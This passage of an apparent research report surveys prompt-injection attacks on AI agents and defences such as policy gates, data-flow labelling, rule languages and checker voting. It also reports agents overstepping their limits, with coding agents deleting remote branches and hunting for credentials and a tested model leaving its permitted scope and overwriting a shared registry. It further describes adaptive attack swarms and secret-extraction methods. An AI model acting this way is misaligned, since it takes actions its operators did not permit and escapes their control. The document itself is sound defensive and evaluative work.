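The formula overestimates success because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed in nine scenarios out of ten and succeed half the time in the tenth. The average success rate is 5%, but even unlimited attempts would break no more than a tenth of the scenarios. The competition results fit this pattern. If participants had spread their roughly 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 evenly across the 37 scenarios, and each attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios. They broke only 13, although uneven effort may explain some of the difference.

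How often attacks succeed depends on the operator's workflow. An agent may resist thousands of attempts to make it leak a password but quickly comply when asked to change a delivery address. Averages hide this difference, so a test report should give both the share of attempts that worked and the share of scenarios that an attacker eventually broke. When Gray Swan tested Reflection's model, Beam, with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario, individual injections rarely worked, but the attacker could still succeed in most scenarios by trying repeatedly.

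An attacker can reuse a text that has worked once. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when repeated on the same model. An attacker who needed 139 attempts to find a working text may then need only one or two more to make it work on the next van.

### Attackers who adapt

Many tests of defences use a fixed list of attacks, so they don't measure how well a defence works against an attacker who adapts to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, trained attacker models and human participants. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates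 near zero.

Two of the defences relied on the wording of the prompt: one marked off part of the text with special delimiters, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks, succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence alone and gave the attacker ample computing power, so an attacker with less computing power who faced several defences together might succeed much less often.

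The models in that study are now old, but the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks remains. Reflection planted one fixed message in the material that 11 models read while working on two sets of tasks. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested three of those models with a swarm of 16 attacking agents, which shared notes and could query the target up to 320 times per scenario. The swarm used Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker they tried.

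| Target model | Fixed attack: share of runs | Swarm: scenarios broken in 150 queries | Swarm: scenarios broken in 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 99% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0–0.1% | 99% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0–0.2% | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not tested | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not tested | 13% | 34% |

The fixed and adaptive columns come from different tasks and count different things, so the exact difference between them means little. Still, an operator who saw only the fixed results would have rated the first three models as almost immune, and the adaptive results reverse that rating.

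The actions that the swarm tried to inject were harmless. In one of the 100 scenarios, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record a blood-pressure reading. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model keeps to its user's task, separately from whether it detects harmful instructions. A model might resist more strongly if the injected action were obviously harmful. The team also switched off the defences that Google normally runs around its Gemini models. In a smaller test with those defences on, a GLM-5.3 swarm succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries, while an older public attack tool succeeded in two.

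These results also qualify the earlier point about independence. If every query had the same chance of success, an attack that broke 13% of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios after 150 queries would break about 26% after 320. The swarm broke 34%, which suggests that its agents were learning as they went. Repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts when scenarios differ, and more often when attackers learn. The formula therefore gives a rough estimate but cannot be used to set a safe number of attempts.

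The attacker's ability matters as much as the number of queries. When Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the swarm, it broke 27% of the scenarios on another copy of itself within 150 queries, while Gemini 4 Argon broke 66%. A model's measured resistance can therefore fall when attackers get a better model, even though the defending model has not changed.

### Nine defences against one attacker

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared defences that depend on the model with a check in separate software. They put three secrets, including an authentication token, in a chatbot's instructions, and an automated attacker tried to extract them in conversation. Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and revised its approach between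 rounds.

| Defence | Rounds until a near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Screening the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Filtering the chatbot's replies | none in 500 |
| All of the above | none in 500 |
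| All except the reply filter | none in 500, but minor leaks |

Only the two configurations with a reply filter prevented all leaks. The filter is ordinary software that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions, so it stops a word-for-word leak even if an attacker persuades the model to produce one. Screening incoming messages also happened outside the model's main conversation, but it failed because an attacker can phrase a request in endless ways.

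The last row complicates the claim that only the filter worked, because several imperfect defences combined without it did far better than any of them alone. They let through 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks, but these revealed only fragments of the instructions or the chatbot's name. The highest score was 0.10, and a single secret would have scored 0.30.

The filter's perfect score is also partly due to how the test measured leaks. The scoring program counted a leak when a reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or a run of words from its instructions, which is almost exactly what the filter blocks. A paraphrased or encoded secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. They report a total of 15,000 attacks on the filter but describe six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.

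The test did not include tool use, instructions hidden in outside material, or attacks that build up over several messages. Software can search for a secret because it is a known string of characters, but it can't find a dangerous route or a bad antenna setting that way. To stop those, an operator needs a policy gate, which is ordinary software that allows or blocks each proposed action by fixed rules.

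The test shows that a short trial can be misleading. The chatbot with security rules at both ends of its prompt had leaked only a fragment of its instructions after 25 rounds, but nearly all of them by round 277.

### What training has achieved

Developers can also train a model on successful attacks so that it learns to ignore them. Newer models are much harder to attack, which supports this approach. Within 150 queries, the swarm run by Gemini 4 Argon broke 97% of scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash but 13% on Gemini 4 Argon itself. Swarms run by weaker models broke at most about 3% of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios within the same limit. An attacker now needs a more capable model and more attempts, which cost money and give the operator more chances to notice.

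Other developers report uneven progress. Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, gives an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, according to Schneier on Security. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rate of 5.5% in the same test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rate for OpenAI's models barely changed, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%, was the most resistant model not made by Anthropic.

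Anthropic also reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser-use scenarios. By the 3/*n* rule, that result is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were independent and represented the attacks the agent will meet. Anthropic designed the test, and different attackers might do better.

Companies' own figures are difficult to compare because they report different measures. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 4.8 showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts, while OpenAI's document on GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks. Results also depend on how successes are counted. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, a language model classified 19.6% of attacks as successful, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%.

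Training on more attacks does not always produce a more resistant model. He and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on attacks from two automated tools. One tool had succeeded on 68.75% of its practice tasks and the other on 33.39%. When they attacked the trained copies in new ways, the highest attack success rate was 47.5% for the copy trained on the more successful tool's attacks and 27.5% for the other. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, gives these rates as 19 and 11 tasks out of 40. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups.

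He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to repetition. Once a tool found a trick that worked, it tended to reuse it in different words, so the model saw thousands of versions of a few attacks. Their system, PIPETTE, gives the attacking tool an extra reward when it succeeds with a new technique. It also trains the agent to keep working on the user's task, since a model can otherwise learn to avoid attacks by giving up. On the same 40 tasks, attackers who revised their injections over about 250 attempts succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases against three models trained this way. Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks after the training, 65% compared with 62% before.

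An operator who reads that a developer tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks should therefore ask how many different techniques those attacks used. A useful report would also state how many attempts the attacker had, which model they used, and whether they knew about the defences.

The disagreement over training is mainly about whether falling attack success rates will eventually make other protection unnecessary. Schneier on Security argues that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. Kurakin and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion and recommend further defences around the model, because in their experiments more capable models resisted attacks better but also made better attackers. Their results support using training to reduce the number of harmful candidate outputs, but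 not letting the model alone decide whether a fleet-wide update or a robot's movement is safe.

### Attacks and overreach outside tests

Success rates in tests do not measure how often attacks will occur, but people have already placed injections in public documents. Kurakin and colleagues describe researchers who put instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to write favourable reviews. Deep and colleagues describe ShadowPrompt, a weakness in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome that security researchers demonstrated in March 2026. A user only had to visit a malicious web page for the page to inject instructions and extract the user's data.

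Attacks probably succeed more often than known cases suggest, because a successful attack may leave no sign in the agent's answer. An operator therefore cannot conclude from a lack of complaints that nobody has attacked the agent.

Training against injection also does little to stop agents from exceeding their authority when no attacker is involved, as coding agents in Anthropic's incident log did when they deleted remote branches and searched for other credentials. Gray Swan tested Beam for this behaviour in simulated environments. In a security exercise, Beam stayed within its permitted scope in all five runs when it could finish that way, but went outside the scope in four of five runs when it could not. In another task, where Beam could make progress only by overwriting a shared package registry, it overwrote the registry in three of five runs.

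Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but the difference between the two versions of the exercise matters for the mobile operator. Its agent might behave well for months when it has permission to repair the faults it finds, then exceed its authority the first time it finds one it isn't allowed to repair.

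## How can a workflow be built so that a misled model cannot carry out a harmful action?

Even a well-trained model will sometimes propose what an attacker wants. The workflow can still prevent harm if the model only proposes actions and a policy gate outside the model decides which ones to carry out. The gate does not have to detect an attack or determine why the model proposed an action.

Suppose an engineer asks the mobile operator's agent to find out why calls are dropping in cell 12 and fix the fault. An attacker has planted an instruction in the fault log to give one device the highest priority on the network. If the agent follows it, that device takes capacity from everyone else in the cell, and an emergency call may fail.

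An approval check is useful only if the agent cannot bypass it. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), only one component, the executor, can call the services that change anything. When the agent proposes an action, a trusted gateway adds the requester's identity and session, writes the whole request in a fixed format, and uses a secret key to compute a short code from it. The policy engine's approval applies only to that code. The executor then recomputes the code and checks that the approval is recent and unused. If the agent changes the target device in the request after approval, the codes no longer match and the executor refuses to act.

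In tests on 629 AgentDojo attacks, this design reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70% to 61%. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, and fewer of these attacks would succeed against newer models, even without a gate. In the same tests, Faramesh, which also puts a gate in front of each action, let 22.9% of the attacks succeed. A gate stops only the actions its rules forbid, so most of the effort goes into choosing those rules.

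### Permissions and typed actions

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions that its current task needs. If the agent that diagnoses faults can read alarms but cannot change settings, it cannot carry out the planted request. The agent that repairs faults needs to change settings, but the operator can limit its permission to one cell and have it expire when the repair ticket closes. An attack on that cell could still succeed while the ticket is open.

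OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there. Limiting an agent's actions is harder when agents delegate tasks to one another. Lotfi and Karim point to existing web standards that record a signed chain of delegation, restrict a credential to one service, and tie it to one holder so that a stolen copy is useless. Current agent protocols make these protections optional, so one agent cannot assume that another uses them.

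The operator can also restrict the agent to typed actions, which have a fixed name and fixed fields, each with a permitted range. For example, the operator might offer `set_priority(device, level, minutes)` instead of letting the agent write any configuration command. The device must be registered in the cell, the level must be from 1 to 3, and the time cannot exceed 60 minutes. The agent then cannot request the highest network priority for an unlimited time, but it can still request level 3 for the attacker's device for an hour and repeat the request when the hour is over.

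### Fixing the plan before reading the log

The planted text works because the model that reads the log also chooses the next action. A workflow can divide these jobs between two models, an arrangement that the software developer Simon Willison called the dual-LLM pattern. The planning model receives the engineer's request and the tool descriptions but not the outside material. The reading model processes that material and can return values, such as a component name, but cannot call tools.

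For cell 12, the planning model might produce a plan to read the log, have the reading model identify the faulty component, restart that component, and measure dropped calls again. This plan has no step that changes a device's priority, and nothing in the log can add one.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) estimated in *The LLMbda Calculus* how much this separation achieves by itself. AgentDojo's banking tests combine 16 user tasks with nine attacks, for a total of 144 pairs. In 97 pairs, the attack needs an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so fixing the plan in advance should defeat it. In the other 47, the plan already contains an action that the attacker could use.

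Suppose the engineer instead asks the agent to find the device with the most failed calls and give it priority for an hour. The plan now includes `set_priority`, and the attacker only has to make the reading model return the wrong device. An attacker can also exploit a plan with branches. If the plan raises a device's priority when the log shows congestion and restarts a component otherwise, false log entries can determine which branch runs.

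Setting a plan in advance also requires a request that says what to do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with an automated attacker that revised its injections. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the material the model read determine the action, as in "fix the fault the way the log recommends", than when the user named the action. People often delegate like this because they do not know what the action should be.

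The same tests support restricting an agent's actions rather than trying to detect hostile text. Five defences had almost completely stopped fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but only one of them, Progent, also held up against the adaptive attacker. Progent limits the agent's tool calls to what the user's request needs. The four defences that failed included a purpose-built injection detector.

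### How CaMeL tracks data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds information-flow control to the two-model design. Information-flow control attaches labels to data that record where it came from and who may see it, then checks the labels before the data can affect an action. CaMeL works in four steps:

1. The planning model writes its plan as a short Python program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the reading model whenever the program needs something from outside text, and stores the answer in a variable that the planning model never sees.
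3. The interpreter labels each value and passes the labels on to everything computed from it. A sum of one trusted and one untrusted number is untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the policy for that tool.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the general form of the last check. A call is permissible if

ℓ ⊑ π<sub>*f*</sub> and ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> ⊑ π<sub>*i*</sub> for every argument *i*

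Here ℓ is the label on the choice of tool, ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the label on argument *i*, and each π is the limit that the policy sets. The symbol ⊑ means that the label stays within the limit. A trusted value is within any trust limit, but an untrusted value is within the limit only if the policy accepts untrusted data. For secrecy, the agent may send a value only if every recipient has permission to read it.

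In the priority example, the level and the time come from the engineer and are trusted, while the device comes from the log and is untrusted. If the policy for `set_priority` requires a trusted device, CaMeL blocks the call whichever device the reading model returned. That stops the attack, but when the log is genuine, it also stops the agent from doing what the engineer asked.

### What CaMeL costs

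Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the AgentDojo banking tests with and without its policies. Without them, CaMeL still separates planning from reading but does not check labels.

| Policies | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks blocked, of completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 239 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 378 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 231 of 231 |
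| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 357 of 357 |

Turning the policies on stopped the last five successful attacks but almost halved the number of tasks completed. The task figures come from runs without an attack, which are fairer than runs under attack because some of AgentDojo's planted texts overwrite information that the task needs, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out.

The 48 runs are three repetitions of 16 tasks, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain, and Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with a system of their own. However, they cite a similar loss in AgentDojo's Slack tests, where a different design called TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only a modest loss for FIDES, a design that also tracks labels, so the size of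 the loss evidently depends on the policies and the tasks. According to *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that filter text or reword the prompt, because it has to generate whole programs.

Randori, built by Garby and colleagues, recovers many of the lost tasks through endorsement, an explicit step in the program that marks an untrusted value as trusted. It completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies, and two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. In both cases the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori blocked that attack but could not do tasks of this kind. CaMeL's threat model excludes such requests. When the user has told the agent to obey a file, labelling an instruction as coming from that file does not establish whether the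 instruction is genuine.

### Where data tracking fails

Tracking protects a workflow only against information flows that the labels capture. CaMeL relabels a variable when the program changes it, so it misses what someone could infer from the variable staying the same. Garby and colleagues also found that the tracking does not cover the software that restarts a failed program. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal a little about secret data, and unlimited retries can reveal much more.

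The labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a workflow of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with its data policies off. A coordinating agent received a database summary containing planted text as untrusted data and put it into a message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted text and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider. In the telecommunications example, a supplier's agent could pass on a summary of the poisoned log in the same way.

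Multi-CaMeL addresses this weakness by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeping the labels attached. In simulated multi-agent tasks run with five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures differ only slightly, but an attacker who knows about the weakness can target it. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, although the loss was modest for the strongest models.

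False data can also do harm even if it contains no instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that such attacks succeeded in 25.0% of attempts when CaMeL only separated the two models, and in none when it used its strictest tracking.

### Rule languages

An operator can also write rules about particular actions without redesigning the agent. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, developed a small language for this. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and a response. A rule for the network agent could have these parts:

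- Trigger: the agent is about to change a device's priority.
- Check: no open repair ticket names the device.
- Response: ask an engineer.

This rule would catch the planted request unless the attacker's device were on a ticket. Other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider, but reconsidering returns the decision to the model that may have been misled.

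In simulated household tasks, an agent without rules carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With AgentSpec it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Each check took milliseconds. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test. The result shows that AgentSpec's rule language can express the right rules, but an operator would have to come up with them without knowing what an attacker will try.

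They also asked OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, to write rules from a few examples. Its rules caught 71% of the hazardous household plans and 87% of the risky code, and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. More recent evidence suggests that translating requirements into formal rules is still difficult. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. A mistranslated rule is dangerous because the gate will enforce it exactly as written, giving the operator false confidence.

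*ActGov* (2026) uses a model to draft rules from tool descriptions, records of normal work and past attacks, but leaves each decision to executable rules. The records help find rules that are too strict, and the past attacks help find missing ones. While the agent is running, a model still sorts the situation into fixed categories for the rules to use, so if it picks the wrong category, the decision could be wrong even if every rule is right.

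### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a designer can apply before writing any detailed rules. In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, meaning a person's approval or another reliable check. The network agent has all three because it reads logs that outsiders can influence (A), has access to the network's controls (B), and changes settings (C). The operator could remove A by letting it read only material from verified sources, remove B by confining it to a simulated network, or restrict C by having an engineer approve every change. An agent can also switch from one pair to another during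 a session if the switch prevents untrusted text from leading to a harmful action.

In the priority example, requiring approval stops the attack if the engineer notices that the device is unrelated to the fault. Restricting the inputs stops it only if the attacker cannot write to a verified source, and a fault log from the operator's own equipment may look like a verified source. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it. The rule does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive permissions, so it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

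### Harm within the rules

All of these methods leave the agent some choices that can do harm. The network agent may have permission to restart any component in cell 12. If false log entries lead it to restart a working component during a busy hour, it causes an outage without breaking a rule. SecureClaw's guarantee has the same limit, because the executor confirms that policy allows the request but not that the user wanted it.

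The network agent could also identify the fault correctly and still propose a harmful repair. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas et al., 2026) therefore evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. Its framework, which covers chemical plants, defines three levels of authority: giving advice, proposing changes for approval, and acting within fixed limits. The model's authority can shrink when the evidence gets worse, but the model cannot expand it by claiming an emergency.

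Each proposal must pass all five checks, which cover the completeness of its record, its evidence, its understanding of the hazard, its permission and its physical consequences. Waiting, verifying a measurement and calling a person all count as valid actions, so an agent with an incomplete diagnosis can pass by choosing one of these instead of acting on that diagnosis. The first release covers only a reactor and a distillation column, and a mobile operator would have to write its own profile of hazards and procedures.

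Blocking individual actions may also prevent an agent from completing much useful work. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service tasks in τ-bench where blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. The agents looked for other routes to the goal, some of which were also unsafe. Dantas and colleagues warn that this finding comes from a single study, and they give most of their review's main claims the lowest certainty rating. Still, an operator should measure how many tasks an agent finishes safely as well as how many actions the gate blocks.

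An attacker may also get harmful requests approved by editing the gate's rules, the list of registered devices or the open tickets. Ma and Schmid state that their guarantees fail if an attacker takes over the gateway or the executor. They also assume that the system has classified its sensitive data correctly and that its clocks roughly agree, since approvals expire. The agent should not have permission to change any of these.

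### From single actions to whole trajectories

Permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result, as with the agent that gradually lowered the priority of the public-safety slice. Suppose a rule allows the agent to cut a slice's capacity by at most 5% at a time. The gate would approve ten such cuts in a row, leaving 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, of the original capacity. A rule that limits the total cut to 10% a day would block the third cut, but to apply it the gate has to keep a record of the agent's earlier actions.

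Lotfi and Karim argue that security work should move from checking single actions to checking trajectories, meaning the whole sequence of an agent's actions and their effects. Several designs from 2026 do this. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls, and the gate allows a call only if the sequence so far, with that call added, could be the start of a permitted one. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes ContrAgent, which enforces four types of rule that a check on single calls cannot express:

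| The rule depends on | Example from ContrAgent | A similar rule for the network agent |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Refund only after a policy check | Change a setting only after saving a backup |
| History | Do not alter a file after its money-laundering check | Do not alter a configuration after its safety check |
| Count | At most two transfers | At most two priority changes per ticket |
| Untrusted reading | Reconfirm before sending anything after reading untrusted content | Reconfirm before any change after reading the log |

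ContrAgent caught one constructed violation of each type and raised no false alarm on a compliant sequence. This test shows what the rules can express but doesn't measure how well they work in practice. The rule on reading untrusted content would stop the poisoned log from changing a priority unnoticed, but the network agent reads logs in almost every task, so engineers would have to confirm almost every change.

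More detailed records could make the rule less intrusive. FORGE, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), keeps a graph of which messages, tool results and approvals influenced each action, including those from other agents. A rule can then require confirmation only for actions that the log influenced, rather than for every action that came after it.

The available tests provide only limited evidence that trajectory checks work better in practice. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that existing sets of agent tasks mostly lack the approvals, timestamps and changes of state that such rules need. Without them, a rule about sequences did little more than flag risky types of action, which a list of keywords could do as well. Trajectory checks also require someone to foresee the harmful combination, and an attacker who knows that the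 gate adds up changes over a day can spread them over a week.

### Proofs about agent skills

Agents increasingly load skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts for a particular type of task. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes proving that a skill can never use a capability, such as reading files or contacting a network address, that it has not declared. The proof assumes that the model might request anything and relies on software to intercept every request.

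The proposal combines three methods. The first analyses the scripts without running them to work out the largest set of effects they could have. The second checks every tool call against the list of declared capabilities. The third searches all short sequences of calls for a violation, which is feasible only while the number of capabilities and the length of the sequences stay small. With ten declared capabilities, plus one symbol for anything undeclared, there are 11<sup>8</sup>, or about 214 million, sequences of eight calls.

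Such a proof could show that a skill for restarting components can never change a device's priority. But if a skill legitimately declares priority changes, it could favour the attacker's device and the proof would still hold. Metere implemented the methods in his own company's framework and demonstrated them on a sample skill, so nobody has yet shown how well they work on the large and varied skills that agents use.

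### Use in products

Some products already apply simple rules to single actions. *ActPlane* (2026) cites the hooks in Anthropic's Claude Code and the approval policies in OpenAI's Codex as examples of fixed pattern matching on tool calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes the defences that developers ship with agents as mostly rule-based.

A standard interface between an agent and its tools does not provide such a gate. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with two common interfaces in their default configurations, and 73.5% of attack scenarios succeeded with one interface and 62.6% with the other. Models have since become harder to mislead, but the operator still has to add and configure the gate.

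There is much less public evidence that companies use full information-flow control or trajectory checks in commercial agents. The results for CaMeL, FIDES, Randori and multi-CaMeL come from simulated tasks, and Meta illustrates its Rule of Two with hypothetical agents. A mobile operator that wants these protections today would probably have to build much of the gate in-house and write the rules for its own network.

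## Can checkers, voting and redundancy separate safe candidates from harmful ones?

A policy gate lets through harmful actions that its rules allow, so the operator may want further checks. The agent can produce several candidate outputs for the workflow to choose from, or several checkers can judge one candidate before it takes effect. Whether this helps depends on what the checkers can observe and on how often they make the same mistake.

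### Choosing among several candidates

A language model often gives different answers to the same request, so asking it several times raises the chance that at least one answer is good. The workflow then has to find that answer. A majority vote picks the most common answer, which works for a number or a yes-or-no diagnosis but not for a plan or a program, because the candidates might all be different. The workflow can also run tests on each candidate and keep those that pass, or use a model judge, which is a language model that reads and scores the candidates.

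Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, combined tests and judges on four kinds of task, including secure code and robot plans. The system rejected any candidate that failed one of a few hard checks, such as whether a robot's path avoids collisions, then ranked the rest by a blend of softer scores, some from model judges. Using hard checks and comparing candidates raised the security score for code by up to 0.28, but gained almost nothing where the first answer was usually good. Having a model choose and weight the softer scores for each task added no measurable benefit, because the remaining candidates' scores were too close for new weights to change the winner.

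Judges' scores can be just as close when no hard check comes first. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model judge scored 180 attempts at computer tasks from 0 to 1, and 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. When scores are this close, the way a candidate is written may decide the result. Ramesh and Huang cite audits in which judges agreed well overall but were highly sensitive to the order and format of the candidates.

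Selection can also magnify a checker's mistakes. Suppose a test passes every good candidate and 1% of bad ones. If one candidate in 100 is good, about half of those that pass are bad. The 1% is an average over ordinary use, but an attacker would submit only a bad candidate that passes. If the workflow takes the candidate with the highest score, one such submission can displace all the good ones.

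### Identical outputs, different behaviour

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text on the user's own computer. Someone then published a copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that did the same job but also loaded software that steals information. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test based on this problem. An agent receives an ordinary request, such as redacting a document or converting a table, and finds three programs with similar names that all return the correct result. Two are harmless. The third, a functional counterfeit, also does something the task forbids, such as sending the document elsewhere, writing outside its folder or reading an unrelated file. The agent can read all the code before running it, and neither the task nor the programs contain planted instructions for the agent.

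In the main experiment, four models went through 180 trials, with the counterfeit listed first, second and third equally often. Every output was correct, but the agents ran the counterfeit in 27 of the 60 trials where it came first and in none of the others. In a broader test of 20 models on five kinds of task, agents ran the counterfeit in 167 of 1,500 trials, and it was listed first in 162 of those. These agents succeeded 94.1% of the time judged by their outputs alone, but 83.0% of the time if success also requires that nothing forbidden happened during the run.

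All 27 failures in the main experiment came from the 79 trials in which the agent inspected only one program, and none from the 101 in which it compared all three. The agents had chosen how much to inspect, so this result alone does not prove that comparing helps. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the 60 trials in which the counterfeit came first, this time telling the agents to compare all three programs. Failures fell from 27 to none. In all 27 original failures, the agent had opened the file containing the harmful code and run the program anyway.

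Comparison worked less well when the harmful line was harder to find. Across two sets of instructions, agents ran the counterfeit in 119 of 574 trials (21%) when the line was in the program's main file, and in 165 of 572 (29%) when it was two files further in. On two new kinds of task, comparison made almost no difference, with 25 failures in 60 trials when agents used it and 26 when they did not.

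Seven of the 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, never ran the counterfeit when they had three programs to choose from. When the team offered them only the counterfeit, they ran it in 55 of 175 trials, from 3 of 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 14 of 25 for Kimi K3. Their perfect scores therefore depended on having a better option, and an operator whose agent has only one program for a job can't count on the same result.

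A checker that sees only the request, the input and the output cannot tell a harmless run from a counterfeit one, because these are identical in both. If the two kinds of run are equally likely, the checker does no better than chance. A majority vote doesn't help either, because all three programs return the same answer.

A record of what each program did while running separated the safe programs from the counterfeits perfectly. This result follows from the experiment's design, since each counterfeit caused an event on every input that the researchers knew to look for. In practice, an operator has to decide in advance which events to forbid, and an attacker could write a program that misbehaves only on certain inputs, so a clean trial run would be weak evidence of safety. Limiting what the program can do is safer. If a delivery company runs its redaction program without network access, it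 prevents this particular leak whichever program the agent picks.

### What a vote of three achieves

Suppose three checkers vote on each proposed action, two approvals are enough to carry it out, and each checker misses a harmful action 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least two of them miss the same harmful action is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote approves 2.8% of harmful actions, compared with 10% for one checker.

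Now suppose that half of each checker's misses are on actions that fool all three. These make up 5% of harmful actions. On the remaining 95%, each checker misses independently with probability 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053, and the vote fails with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058

More checkers would not help much, because even a hundred of them would all miss the same 5%.

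Finally, suppose the two honest checkers are independent but an attacker controls the third, which approves everything. The action goes through if either honest checker misses it, with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. This is nearly twice the failure rate of a single honest checker.

The operator could require all three checkers to approve:

| Situation | Two approvals needed | Three approvals needed |
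|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Half of the misses shared | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Attacker controls one vote | 19% | 1% |

Unanimity limits what the attacker can get approved but lets the attacker block any action by voting no. It also rejects more safe actions than a majority vote does. If each honest checker independently rejects 5% of safe actions by mistake, a unanimity rule rejects about 14% of them and a majority rule less than 1%. Blocking a mobile operator's repair during an outage also does harm.

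### Byzantine agents and the 3f + 1 condition

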